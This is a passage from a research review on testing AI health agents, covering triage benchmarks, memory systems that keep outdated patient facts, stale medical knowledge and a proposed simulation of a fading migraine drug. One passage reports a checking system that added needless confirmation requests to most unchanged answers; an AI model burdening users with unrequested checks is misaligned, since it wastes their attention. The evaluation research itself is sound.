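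Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) criticize the test in more detail in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The test's instructions barred ChatGPT Health from asking questions or using outside information, and required it to give its advice as a single letter. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the written answers to letters, including their own. Results on the asthma and diabetes emergencies depended heavily on the format.

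| Wording of the case | Answer as one letter | Answer in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% under-triaged | 35% under-triaged |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% under-triaged | 50% under-triaged |

The difference between 17% and 51.6% doesn't show that newer models are better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one of the 16 variants of each case, and on those same variants ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency out of four. Four cases are too few to support the comparison.

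The 50% figure may also overstate the danger. Every answer counted as a miss in that format advised care the same day, but the four-letter scale has no option for "today", so the judges recorded the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the diabetes case without laboratory results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. That plan is sensible for someone who has a meter and will use it, but its safety depends on what the patient does next, which a single-answer test can't measure.

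Making a model answer by choosing a letter can also make it less likely to recommend emergency care. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation fixes the triage problem, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after the larger comparison.

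Their criticism doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which they could not test because it wasn't available in their region. Their physician reviewer disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency room, which is reasonable for the version without test results but harder to defend for the version with low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health still missed 18 of 48 emergencies (38%) if the symptoms-only asthma case is excluded, and 5 of 32 (16%) if both asthma versions are excluded. All five were diabetic patients whose laboratory results met the criteria for ketoacidosis.

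### Do later versions do better?

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, missed fewer warning signs or necessary referrals than both older models and physicians who answered the same questions. The company estimates that the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. These are OpenAI's own evaluations, and the post doesn't mention the asthma and diabetes cases. Repeating the January test would be a better check, and Mount Sinai says the team plans to evaluate updated versions.

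A newer model isn't necessarily better at triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer versions of models from four families. The share of emergencies correctly identified rose by seven percentage points in one family and by four in another, stayed the same in the third and fell by four in the fourth.

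Overall, the 15 chatbots under-triaged only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and in 97% of all their errors they recommended more urgent care than was needed. These results can't be compared directly with those for asthma and diabetes because the cases differ too much. Each message contained every fact needed for the triage decision and was about 560 words long, more than most people in a crisis would write.

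In the few emergencies they missed, the chatbots often identified severe deterioration but advised care within 24 to 48 hours because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. ChatGPT Health had made much the same mistake with the asthma patient, giving more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences than to the evidence of decline. The chatbots' confidence ratings would not have helped identify the missed emergencies, because they were high for 96% of answers, including every missed emergency.

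### Mistakes that carry over between sessions

Audits are good at catching a wrong claim in a single answer. Researchers can change one detail of a case and rerun it hundreds of times without putting a patient at risk. But to get this control, they usually have to remove the agent's memory. Ramaswamy and colleagues opened a new conversation for every response so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Zhu and colleagues gave their models three days of a student's data and a summary of what was normal for that student. Neither design could reveal an agent acting on an outdated belief, and neither could measure over-reliance, because no patients were involved.

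Even a low error rate per answer can leave several errors in a patient's saved profile. Suppose the man's agent explains one bad day a week and, at an invented rate, saves a false trigger to his profile after one explanation in ten. An audit of single answers would find an error rate of 10%. After a year, his profile would contain about five false triggers on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

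Later answers can also look better supported than they are. If the agent has saved a guess about stress as a fact, as it did with the red wine, it can cite its own profile when it attributes the next attack to stress. A judge who checks that explanation against the supplied data will find stress listed and may accept it. To catch the mistake, the judge would have to trace the entry back to the original guess. Zhu and colleagues propose that explanations separate what was observed, what was missing, what the data weakly suggest and what no one can conclude from them. Saving that breakdown with each entry would make the guess easier to trace.

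A long patient record could make an agent's triage advice more or less urgent. If the record shows that a similar asthma attack put the patient in hospital last winter, the agent might send them to the emergency room sooner. If it instead shows twenty attacks that settled with an inhaler, the agent might treat a dangerous attack as one that an inhaler will settle too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include scripted patient replies to a model's questions, and to score its advice only after that exchange. Researchers would also have to include the twenty earlier attacks in the script to test their effect on the advice.

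## Tests of whether models notice that a memory is out of date

Another group of tests, nearly all from 2026, gives the model a long history in which something about the user has changed. Researchers then check whether the model's answers use the old information or the new. Most tests use everyday facts, such as where someone lives, but a few use medical records.

### How an agent finds an old note

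A language model can only use text in its prompt, and a year of conversations may not fit. *PIA* (2026), which describes a consumer health agent's memory, outlines the usual solution. Software extracts short notes from each conversation, stores them, and adds the few most relevant to the prompt when the user asks something.

To find relevant notes, the software usually converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question and compares the two:

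similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *m* is the embedding of the note. The score is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing.

The formula has no term for time. Suppose the man with migraine has a note from June listing his propranolol dose as 40 mg and one from September listing it as 80 mg. If he asks what dose he is on, both notes match his question about equally well, and trivial differences in wording determine which ranks higher. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with insulin, where confusing two doses could be dangerous.

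### Old versions in the search results

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often similarity search returns an outdated version of a fact. It uses real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Murshed stored every version as a separate statement and asked for the current one. Across 468 test facts, an outdated version came first 53% of the time and the current version 46%. Each fact had about two versions, so the search did roughly as well as picking one at random.

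Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions. But the model that writes the answer reads the top five results, which still contained both a current and an outdated version for 97.4% of questions, the same share as before sorting. Sorting raised the accuracy of the open model GLM-4.6 from 61% to 68% but lowered that of the smaller Qwen2.5 14B from 56% to 33%. Qwen seems to have been sensitive to the order of the statements, because sorting helped it when Murshed presented the same results in reverse.

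Showing the year next to each statement raised both models to about 95%. Overwriting the old version when a new one arrived worked better, at 97% to 98%, without showing dates. However, the software can overwrite a fact only if it detects that two statements describe the same one. A simple similarity rule put the current version first for 86% of facts when every statement used the full name, but for only 51% when later statements used short forms. Patients also vary their wording, and might say "propranolol" in June and "the beta blocker" in September.

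Overwriting can also destroy good information. In a smaller test of 150 facts, one method used a model to correct or delete stored notes whenever a new one arrived. When Qwen was the model, it deleted some facts unrelated to the new statement, and for 13% of facts no version appeared in the search results. A health agent that made this mistake could delete the record of a patient's drug allergy while updating a dose.

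Marking old facts as invalid is safer if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, a widely used memory system, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts correctly, but its default search did not use the marks. Qwen answered 59% of questions correctly with the default search and 89% when Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first.

If the man mentions in October that he stopped a drug in August, an agent that saves only the date of the conversation will date the change two months too late. *PIA* stores both the date of the conversation and the date of the event with each note.

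### Changes that nobody states

People often reveal that something has changed without saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models can infer such changes, using 400 scenarios that language models wrote and researchers checked. In each scenario, the user says something early on that supports a belief, and a later remark makes that belief false without openly contradicting it. The two remarks appear among 50 conversations totalling about 150,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

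Half the scenarios involve a direct change, where both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The other half involve a knock-on change, where a new fact makes a different one out of date. If a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, for example, the agent should stop planning bicycle commutes.

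Chronic illness produces both kinds of change. For a direct change, suppose the man's profile lists four headache days a month, and he later says he had only nine clear days in October. For a knock-on change, suppose the profile says he takes ibuprofen for attacks, and he later mentions that the kidney clinic is monitoring his failing kidneys. Ibuprofen can damage weak kidneys, but he hasn't mentioned this risk and may not know about it.

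Chao and colleagues put three kinds of question to the model in each scenario. In the ibuprofen illustration, they would look like this:

- **A plain question** asks whether the old belief still holds: "Is ibuprofen still a suitable painkiller for him?"
- **A loaded question** assumes that it does: "Since he takes ibuprofen for his attacks, how should he time it on a travel day?"
- **An open request** mentions neither fact: "I can feel a headache coming on. What should I take?"

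The table shows the share of correct answers in May 2026, for direct changes and then for knock-on changes. The first three rows are models that received the conversations directly, and the last two are memory systems built on GPT-4o mini.

| System | Plain question | Loaded question | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
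| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any model without a separate memory system. For direct changes, it got 92% of plain questions right but only 30% of loaded ones, which assumed the old state still held. The new information was in its prompt both times, so it could detect the change when asked about it but usually accepted the outdated assumption in a loaded question. This is worrying for health advice because a patient who doesn't see the link between his kidneys and his painkiller will naturally ask a loaded question.

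LightMem's records show that its search found the new information for 77.5% of loaded questions, but 99% of its answers in those cases were wrong. In one scenario, it correctly answered that the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, then recommended Seattle resources when the question assumed the user still lived there. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. Its search for related notes found the old note in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

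A smaller Gemini model graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 96% of a sample of 240 answers, but it rejected one in six of the open-request answers that the humans accepted. The scores for open requests are therefore probably somewhat too low.

### Deciding when the new information arrives

Chao and colleagues propose their own fix, CUPMem. When new information comes in, a language model compares it with older notes and classifies each note as still valid, outdated, replaced, or uncertain. CUPMem also checks related notes, such as those about the user's routines and travel when a new health problem comes up. It keeps outdated notes as history. Before answering a question, it checks the question's assumptions against these classifications.

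This raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model, GPT-4o mini. Most of the gain came from plain and loaded questions. On open requests, CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, well below what Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without any such system. An agent with this weakness could correctly tell the man that ibuprofen no longer suits him and still put it on his packing list.

When one note becomes outdated, the notes that depend on it can also become unreliable. If "the preventive works" is no longer true, the agent should also reconsider "no need to see the neurologist before spring". In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) published a method that follows such links and marks some dependent notes as needing verification. Following the links reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3 out of 300, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers supplied the links themselves,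 and finding them in a patient's scattered remarks is probably harder than following them.

### Tests on medical records

In September 2026, Haghifam and colleagues compared eight memory systems on four sets of questions about patients, using two different models to write the answers. CUPMem came last in seven of the eight comparisons. One likely reason is that it stores information under a fixed list of headings designed for everyday life, while many of the questions ask for specific clinical details. Haghifam and colleagues were also testing a rival system of their own, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that 68% on everyday facts carries over to medical ones.

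The STAM system moves outdated notes into a separate history. On simulated patients with chronic diseases, it identified only 54% of the cases where a newer note replaced an older one. STAM needs the history as well as the current notes. GPT-5's score on questions about real hospital records fell from 85 to 54 out of 100 when it could see only the notes marked as current.

*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) used the records of 91 hospital patients, which covered almost six years on average. It reports that outdated evidence was the largest source of error for seven of the eight systems analysed. In one case, the patient's latest blood-clotting time was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave 102.8, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. Checking that the number appears in the record wouldn't catch this error, because the record includes the earlier result too.

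Unrelated conversation can make a model worse at tracking a patient's changing condition. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) simulated a year of consultations for 20 patients with chronic diseases. A model that read the history directly answered 77% of questions about the patient's changing condition correctly, but only 66% after the researchers added general health questions and questions about relatives. With similarity search, accuracy on the same questions rose from 55% to 65%. Real patients also ask about their children's coughs and their parents' blood pressure, and an agent would have to keep that information separate from the patient's own history.

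### Scores for newer models

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 STALE scenarios in August. It scored 39.5% overall and again did worst on loaded questions, with 21.5% for direct changes and 12.5% for knock-on ones. The result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini received the full history, while Sonnet 5 received short extracts that contained both the old and the new remark only 58% of the time.

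They then added software that lists what has changed about the user and checks the finished draft against each change, which raised the score to 73.6%. The list matters because an answer can depend on an old assumption without stating it, as when a plan for a morning run assumes that the patient's knees are healthy. When GPT-5.5 searched drafts for outdated assumptions without such a list, it found all of them in answers to loaded questions but only 38% in answers to open requests.

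The check also rewrote 80% of answers in a set where nothing had changed, mostly by adding needless requests for confirmation. A version that made only clear corrections rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Occasionally asking patients whether they still take a medicine seems worth the annoyance, but patients who get that question every day will probably stop reading it.

*TRACE* (2026), a September paper on systems of several agents, reports the highest recent scores. On two groups of knock-on scenarios, a Gemini model scored 91% and 90% with software that controls which memories remain valid, compared with 78% and 70% for a fixed baseline. Even the baseline scores are far above the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on knock-on changes in May, but the set-ups are too different to tell how much of the gain comes from a better model.

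### Outdated medical knowledge

An agent can have a current record of the patient and still give outdated advice, because the model learned medicine from texts written over many years. Guan, Jin and colleagues tested for this in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (May 2026), using a benchmark called TempoMed-Bench. They compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

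GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and one of the other wrong answers only 3%, so most of its wrong recommendations had once been right. These errors are hard for patients to catch because older web pages, and perhaps their own doctor's past advice, will match them. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end, is a poor guide to which advice is safe. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines instead of dropping sharply at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training data because there has been less time for other texts to repeat them. A model may therefore still follow an old guideline even if the replacement was published a year before the cutoff.

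Adding web search tools was not a reliable remedy, as it changed accuracy by between −3% and +14%. Models were also much less accurate about what older guidelines had recommended, scoring only 25% to 54% as high as they did on current ones. If a patient asks why a doctor chose a certain drug in 2015, the model may therefore evaluate that decision against guidelines that didn't exist yet.

### False associations in memory

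An agent's memory can also contain associations that were never true, such as the link between the man's coffee and his headaches. *The Trap of Trajectory* (May 2026) tested the effect of such false associations in four memory systems, using household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. Memory made the agents better at ordinary tasks but also much more likely to act on false associations. For example, adding the memory system A-Mem to the model Qwen3.6-27B raised its success on household tasks from 52% to 76%. On questions designed to trigger a false association with an unrecorded cause, the share of reasoning that relied on that association rose from 7% to 62%.

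Unrecorded causes, such as bad nights the man never mentions, were the worst problem in most of the tests because nothing in memory could reveal the mistake.

The agent's choice of what to save can also create a false association. Suppose a patient eats out on 20 days in 100 and has a headache on 20, and the two are unrelated, so they coincide on four days. If the agent saves only days with a headache or a restaurant meal, it saves 36 days. The patient had a headache on four of the 20 restaurant days but on all 16 of the other saved days, because the agent didn't save days with neither. In the agent's memory, eating out therefore appears to prevent headaches.

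*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a repair that adjusts the embeddings so that search relies less on the context that notes share. In the tests, the repair reduced all three kinds of false association. But better search can't recover the 64 ordinary days that the agent never saved, so a health agent should record uneventful days too.

### A treatment that fades

The weakness on loaded questions probably carries over to a fading treatment. If the man asks how to reorder the preventive "since it's working so well", an agent with the old note in its memory may well agree that it is. But a high score on STALE would be little evidence that an agent can notice the fading, because every STALE scenario contains one remark that makes the old belief false. Chao and colleagues say they did not test gradual change without such a remark, which is how a treatment often loses its effect.

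With the invented rates from earlier, the man taking the preventive drug has a bad week 20% of the time if the drug still works and 60% if it has faded. Suppose the agent initially puts the chance that it has faded at 5%. One bad week raises this to 14%, and three in a row raise it to 59%. An agent that judges each week's report separately against the note "the preventive works" would reach 14% each time and reasonably keep the note, even after three bad weeks. CUPMem's method of checking old notes as new information arrives would need a running count of good and bad weeks to avoid this mistake.

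*TEPA* (August 2026) comes closer to the problem because some of its tests require the agent to infer a change from the results of its own actions. When the right choices completely reversed, an agent that couldn't withdraw old memories did worse than one with no memory. When new facts were stated outright, keeping the latest version did as well as the paper's more elaborate method, with 89% correct. But when a drug gradually stops working, the patient reports only a run of ordinary complaints, so the agent has no updated fact to store. A complete reversal is also easier to detect than a drug that helps a little less each month, so a simulation that follows patients' health over 90 days is a more relevant test.

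## Simulated months of use and what benchmarks leave out

In *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 20 simulated users from real hospital patients' records and had each one talk to a health agent every day for 90 days. They also built HealthJev, the agent that performed best.

### Ninety days with 20 simulated patients

Each user had a different combination of chronic diseases, from high blood pressure alone to five conditions at once. The diagnoses, medicines and test results came from the real record, and the researchers invented a job, a household and a temperament. For example, three of the 20 users liked to experiment on themselves, and two were anxious. A language model played each user, with two or three goals a day, such as reporting a blood pressure reading or asking what to eat. The agent started with no information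 about the user and had to learn everything from the conversations.

This produced 1,800 days of conversation and 4,680 goals. On 86% of days, the user referred to something from 1 to 25 days earlier, or asked a question that depended on it. Another 180 goals tested whether the agent used the latest value, for example by asking on day 45 about a dose that had changed on day 12. A separate language model then gave each day a single score from 0 to 1, based on recall, outdated values, numerical accuracy, the response to critical readings, privacy and whether the user got what they needed.

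| System | Mean daily score |
|---|---|
| HealthJev | 0.668 |
| MemoryBank | 0.634 |
| Mem0 | 0.593 |
| ReAct (no memory) | 0.510 |
| Memp | 0.502 |

All five systems used the same underlying model, so the differences come from how they handle memory. Memp, which is designed to remember how to do tasks, did no better than an agent with no memory.

HealthJev's lead over MemoryBank is less certain than the published p-value of about 0.0001 suggests. That test treats the 1,800 days as independent, but they come from only 20 patients. HealthJev did better for 15 of the 20. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would do better for at least 15 patients about 4% of the time. The benchmark may also favour HealthJev because the same team designed both. For instance, 40% of days tested privacy, and HealthJev's memory was built to hold back sensitive details. The judge wasn't told which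 system it was scoring, though, and the team has released the scripts for others to use.

A bigger problem for judging safety is that each day gets only one score. Li, Deng and colleagues don't report how any system did on questions about replaced values alone. These questions made up 3.8% of goals, or about nine per patient over the 90 days, and medication questions made up 1.8%, or about four. An agent that scored zero on every day with a replaced-value question would lose at most a tenth of the available points, and one that twice ignored a dangerously high blood sugar reading would lose even less.

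The simulated patients' readings also came from the hospital record, whatever the agent advised. If an agent had told a user to stop his blood pressure tablets, his next reading would have been the same. The simulation can therefore detect a forgotten allergy or an old dose, but not a mistake that keeps the evidence against it from appearing, as the belief about red wine did.

### A filter for new lessons

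HealthJev has a safeguard against storing wrong inferences. After each completed case, the agent drafts a lesson, and a small model called JevGate decides whether to keep it. This typically takes less than a tenth of a second, so checking every lesson is practical.

JevGate's accuracy is modest. On 600 test decisions, half of which should have been "keep" and half "reject", it agreed with the reference decision 73.5% of the time, compared with 53.2% before training. In use, it kept 81.8% of lessons. If it was as accurate in use as in the test, it must have let through at least a third of the lessons it should have rejected. (A filter that keeps 82% of all lessons must keep at least 82% of the good ones, and an average of 73.5% then means it rejects at most 65% of the bad ones.)

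JevGate is also given the correct answer to each case before it decides, which a patient's agent would not be. Li, Deng and colleagues could provide these answers because they tested it on six other tasks, including medical calculations, eye images and genetics questions. Nobody has an answer key for whether red wine caused a particular headache. A filter for the migraine agent would have to rely on how plausible a claim sounds, and "wine triggers his attacks" sounds very plausible.

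### Evidence spread over many admissions

Many patients will use an agent for longer than 90 days. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark from July, uses several years of hospital records from each of 100 patients, with about 30 admissions per patient. A language model turned every admission into a conversation between doctor and patient, then wrote 17,892 short questions about these conversations. Half the questions concern a single admission and half concern several. A third of all the questions ask for information that the record doesn't contain, and the correct response is to say so.

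GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88% of the answerable questions about a single admission, but only 40% of those that spanned several. Every other model also did worse when it had to combine information from several admissions. MedGemma-27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training, scored 13% on questions about several admissions, compared with 24% for the ordinary version. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

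Questions like "Is the drug helping less than it did in spring?" are harder because no single conversation contains the answer. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 45% of questions about how a condition had progressed from one admission to another.

Adding a memory system helped, mostly by making models more likely to say that a question had no answer. With the system Mem0, Gemma3-27B's success rate rose from 53% to 88% on unanswerable questions, but only from 34% to 43% on answerable ones. This caution is useful when a patient asks about a test he never had, but less so when the record does show that a drug is failing and the agent replies that it can't tell.

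*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz et al., 2026) used 1,000 of these questions to compare ways of choosing which parts of the history a model sees, testing four small open models. When Qwen3-8B saw only the most recent admissions, it answered 84% of questions correctly if the evidence was at most two admissions from the end of the history, but 36% if it was more than 20 back. Searching the whole history for relevant passages and extracted facts raised the 36% to 61%. An agent that reads only recent sessions would have the same problem with a drug whose effect is fading, because it would no longer see how the patient was before he started taking it.

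Models also scored higher on answerable questions with searching than with the full history, averaging 62% and 57% when Mistral is excluded. Including Mistral widens the gap to 63% and 45%, because it failed to produce a valid answer to 821 of the 1,000 questions when given the full history.

The models did worst on questions with an unsupported premise, such as why the doctors stopped a drug that nobody had stopped. Given the full history, they rejected the premise only 15% of the time on average. The best method, which showed them a list of extracted facts, raised this to 34%. Two LLM judges agreed on only 79% of answers, so small differences between methods mean little. In the original study, GPT-5.1 correctly handled 90% of the unanswerable questions, which suggests that larger models are much better at this, although the set-ups differed.

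### What eight benchmarks ask

These studies are unusual in covering long histories. In *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) reviewed eight benchmarks that test LLMs on questions about people's own health data. Of the 27,801 tasks they categorized, 99.5% were data analysis, mostly requests for a value, an average or a trend, such as "How many minutes did I sleep today?" The other 0.5%, roughly 140 tasks, covered advice, checks on data quality and help with setting up tracking.

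That percentage is approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much of the sorting and was 90% accurate when the researchers checked a quarter of the tasks, so the true share of rare categories could be noticeably different. The count also leaves out two benchmarks that aren't fully public, including DM-Bench, which focuses on decisions about diabetes. The review excluded tests of clinical tasks such as adjusting a dose, which partly explains why only one of the eight covered medication use. Still, the imbalance is far too large for these problems to account for it.

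Several of the gaps concern errors that matter for chronic illness:

- Only DM-Bench asked about delayed effects. People often want to know whether symptoms follow a day after drinking alcohol, or after two or more bad nights.
- None tested whether a model notices a change in how someone records their data. If the man with migraine switches from logging every evening to logging only bad days, his headaches will seem to become more frequent.
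- Those that others can reuse to test new systems scored a single reply, so they couldn't reward a model for asking a useful question first.

A high score on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence that a model gives good advice. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar didn't assess whether the benchmarks measure safety, and they say future work should.

### A simulated patient whose treatment fades

None of these benchmarks includes a drug that stops working, from a known date, while the patient keeps taking it. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 100 synthetic users who each have one to five years of daily readings. A formula produces each reading from the user's normal level, random variation and the effects of events such as a new exercise routine, so the researchers know the true cause of every change. No system scored above 31% on questions about why something had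 happened, though a partly correct list of causes earned nothing. In the benchmark's formula, an effect builds up after an event starts and fades only after the event ends, so a drug's effect would never fade while the patient was still taking it.

A small change to this approach would fill the gap. The design below is a proposal based on the evidence so far. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are illustrative.

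The simulation lasts a year and begins with eight weeks before the man starts his preventive drug, which gives the agent a baseline. From then on, his risk of a headache each day is:

risk = base risk × (1 − 0.5 × share of doses taken × drug strength)

His base risk of a headache is 40% a day. If he takes every dose and the drug is at full strength (1), his risk is 20%, or six headache days in a 30-day month. The drug's strength starts to fall on a hidden date that varies between runs, and it reaches 0.25 six weeks later. His risk is then 35%, or 10.5 headache days a month.

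The test also needs patients who get worse for other reasons, and one who doesn't get worse.

| Simulated patient | Hidden change | Headache days a month | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading drug | Drug strength falls from 1 to 0.25 | 6, then 10.5 | Check for missed doses, then suggest an appointment about the drug |
| Missed doses | Doses taken fall from all to a quarter | 6, then 10.5 | Discover the missed doses and help with the routine |
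| Night shifts | Base risk rises from 40% to 70% | 6, then 10.5 | Notice the new shifts and leave the drug alone |
| No change | None | 6 throughout | Leave the treatment alone |

If the changes happen at the same pace and the simulation uses the same random numbers, the first three patients will have headaches on exactly the same days. No analysis of those dates could tell the patients apart, so the agent has to ask them questions. Like the girl with asthma, the patient who misses doses says he takes his medication, but he gives his true refill dates if the agent asks. An agent that always blames the drug or always blames the patient will fail with at least one of them, because this man is missing doses while another man's drug is losing its effect.

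### Distractors and the patient's replies

The patient never says that the drug has stopped working. He mentions headaches as they occur, along with plenty of other things that could mislead the agent:

- A cold causes one bad week a month before the hidden change, and then he recovers.
- He starts eating a new cheese in the week when the change begins. It has no effect on his headaches.
- He asks about his mother's blood pressure tablets, whose dose has just changed.
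- He skips ordinary days in his diary for three weeks.
- He asks how to reorder the drug "since it's working so well", once before the change and once after it.

A language model can write these messages, but the formula should determine when he has a headache. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examines how biased feedback from a simulated user can distort comparisons between agents. If the language model also chose the symptoms, it might make them milder when the agent was friendlier.

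This simulated patient must be able to act on advice, unlike the patients in HealthJev's benchmark. If the agent tells him to stop the drug and he does, the share of doses he takes falls to zero and his headaches increase. The researchers should decide in advance how often he follows advice, and repeat the simulation with a patient who always follows it and one who never does.

### Delay, false alarms, harm and escalation

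Delay to revision is the time from the start of the hidden change until the agent stops relying on the belief that the drug works. Asking the agent every week whether the drug still works would help it notice the change, since the STALE results suggest that models detect a change far better when asked about it directly. Researchers could instead copy the agent each week, ask the copy a fixed set of questions, and then delete the copy, so that the original never sees the questions.

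Psychologists already measure delays like this with reversal tasks, in which the rewarded choice changes without warning. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes one in which people and language models use rewards to learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to made-up words. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), the better of two options changed after trial 50. Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in such experiments, adapted only weakly on average, and some runs didn't adapt at all. An average delay would hide such cases, so the fading-drug test should also report how many agents never adapt.

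Some delay is unavoidable because the first extra headaches could be due to chance. A CUSUM chart tuned to a sudden rise from 20% to 35% would take roughly five weeks to detect it if the chart gave a false alarm about once a year, and longer if the rise were gradual. Running this chart on the same diary would give a fair comparison. An agent that takes seven weeks is doing reasonably well, but one that takes six months is probably still relying on its old note, as the running average did.

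A false alarm occurs when the agent wrongly concludes that the drug has stopped working. Researchers would count false alarms in the patient with no change, and in the other patients before any change occurs. An agent that declares the drug a failure every month would have an excellent delay score, so researchers need to report delay and false alarms together. Setbacks are normal in chronic illness, and Lin and colleagues warn that a narrow evaluation can wrongly count them as failure.

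Clinicians should agree on a list of harmful advice before the test begins. It should include telling the patient to stop or increase the drug without seeing a doctor, to give up a harmless food indefinitely, or to postpone a neurology appointment because the drug "works". It should also include encouraging him to take a triptan for every attack. That would have been acceptable in spring, when he had six headache days a month, but at 10.5 days the same advice takes him past the limit for overuse.

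Escalation means sending the patient to the right care at the right time. Once there is reasonable evidence that the drug is becoming less effective, the agent should suggest a routine appointment. On one randomly chosen day, the patient also reports a sudden, extremely severe headache and slurred speech, and the agent should tell him to call emergency services. This tests whether the agent still responds urgently to a dangerous headache after months of ordinary ones.

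An LLM judge could score most of this if it had specific yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the agent ask about missed doses before blaming the drug?" *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long medical conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human experts 92% of the time when it had such questions written for each case, compared with 41% without them. Each measure should be reported separately, because good conversation could offset dangerous advice in a single average.

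A good score would still be limited evidence of safety. Real drugs don't lose their effect according to a formula, and real patients forget, exaggerate and change the subject in ways that no script covers. Developers could also tune an agent to the test, such as by making it flag any drug as suspect after six months. A bad score would be more informative, because an agent that can't detect that a drug is losing its effect in a clean simulation is unlikely to do so with a real patient. The test also can't measure over-reliance, because the researchers decide how often the simulated patient follows advice.

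## Experiments on how far people follow the advice

Measuring over-reliance takes experiments with real people. Those on health advice mostly ask volunteers to judge someone else's symptoms in a single sitting.

### Following right and wrong advice

The standard method is to give people both correct and incorrect advice and record what they do with each kind.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
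|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Justified trust | Possible over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-use | Justified doubt |

The wrong-advice cell is marked "possible" because following one bad answer can be reasonable if the agent is nearly always right and the patient has no way to check. Comparing the two columns is more informative. Suppose an agent gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and two patients each follow 80. One follows all the right advice and none of the wrong. The other follows 64 right pieces and 16 wrong ones, or 80% of each, which means he can't tell them apart. Both patients follow the agent equally often, so measuring only how often they follow it would miss this difference.

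Having people answer before they see the advice also helps, because it separates those the advice misled from those who were already wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used this design with 46 physicians. With a language model's help, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 65% of the time. A study that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the correct answers they abandoned.

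The same group can make both errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones.

Under-use is hard to establish in chronic illness, where often nobody knows the right answer. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which adults with type 1 diabetes used an adaptive AI insulin calculator for 12 weeks and an ordinary one for another 12. The 33 patients in the analysis accepted 79% of the AI's meal doses and 94% of the ordinary calculator's. Their blood glucose was no better with the AI calculator, so some of the refusals may have been sensible rather than a sign of unjustified distrust. But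 the refusals may also have kept the AI from helping.

### The Oxford trial

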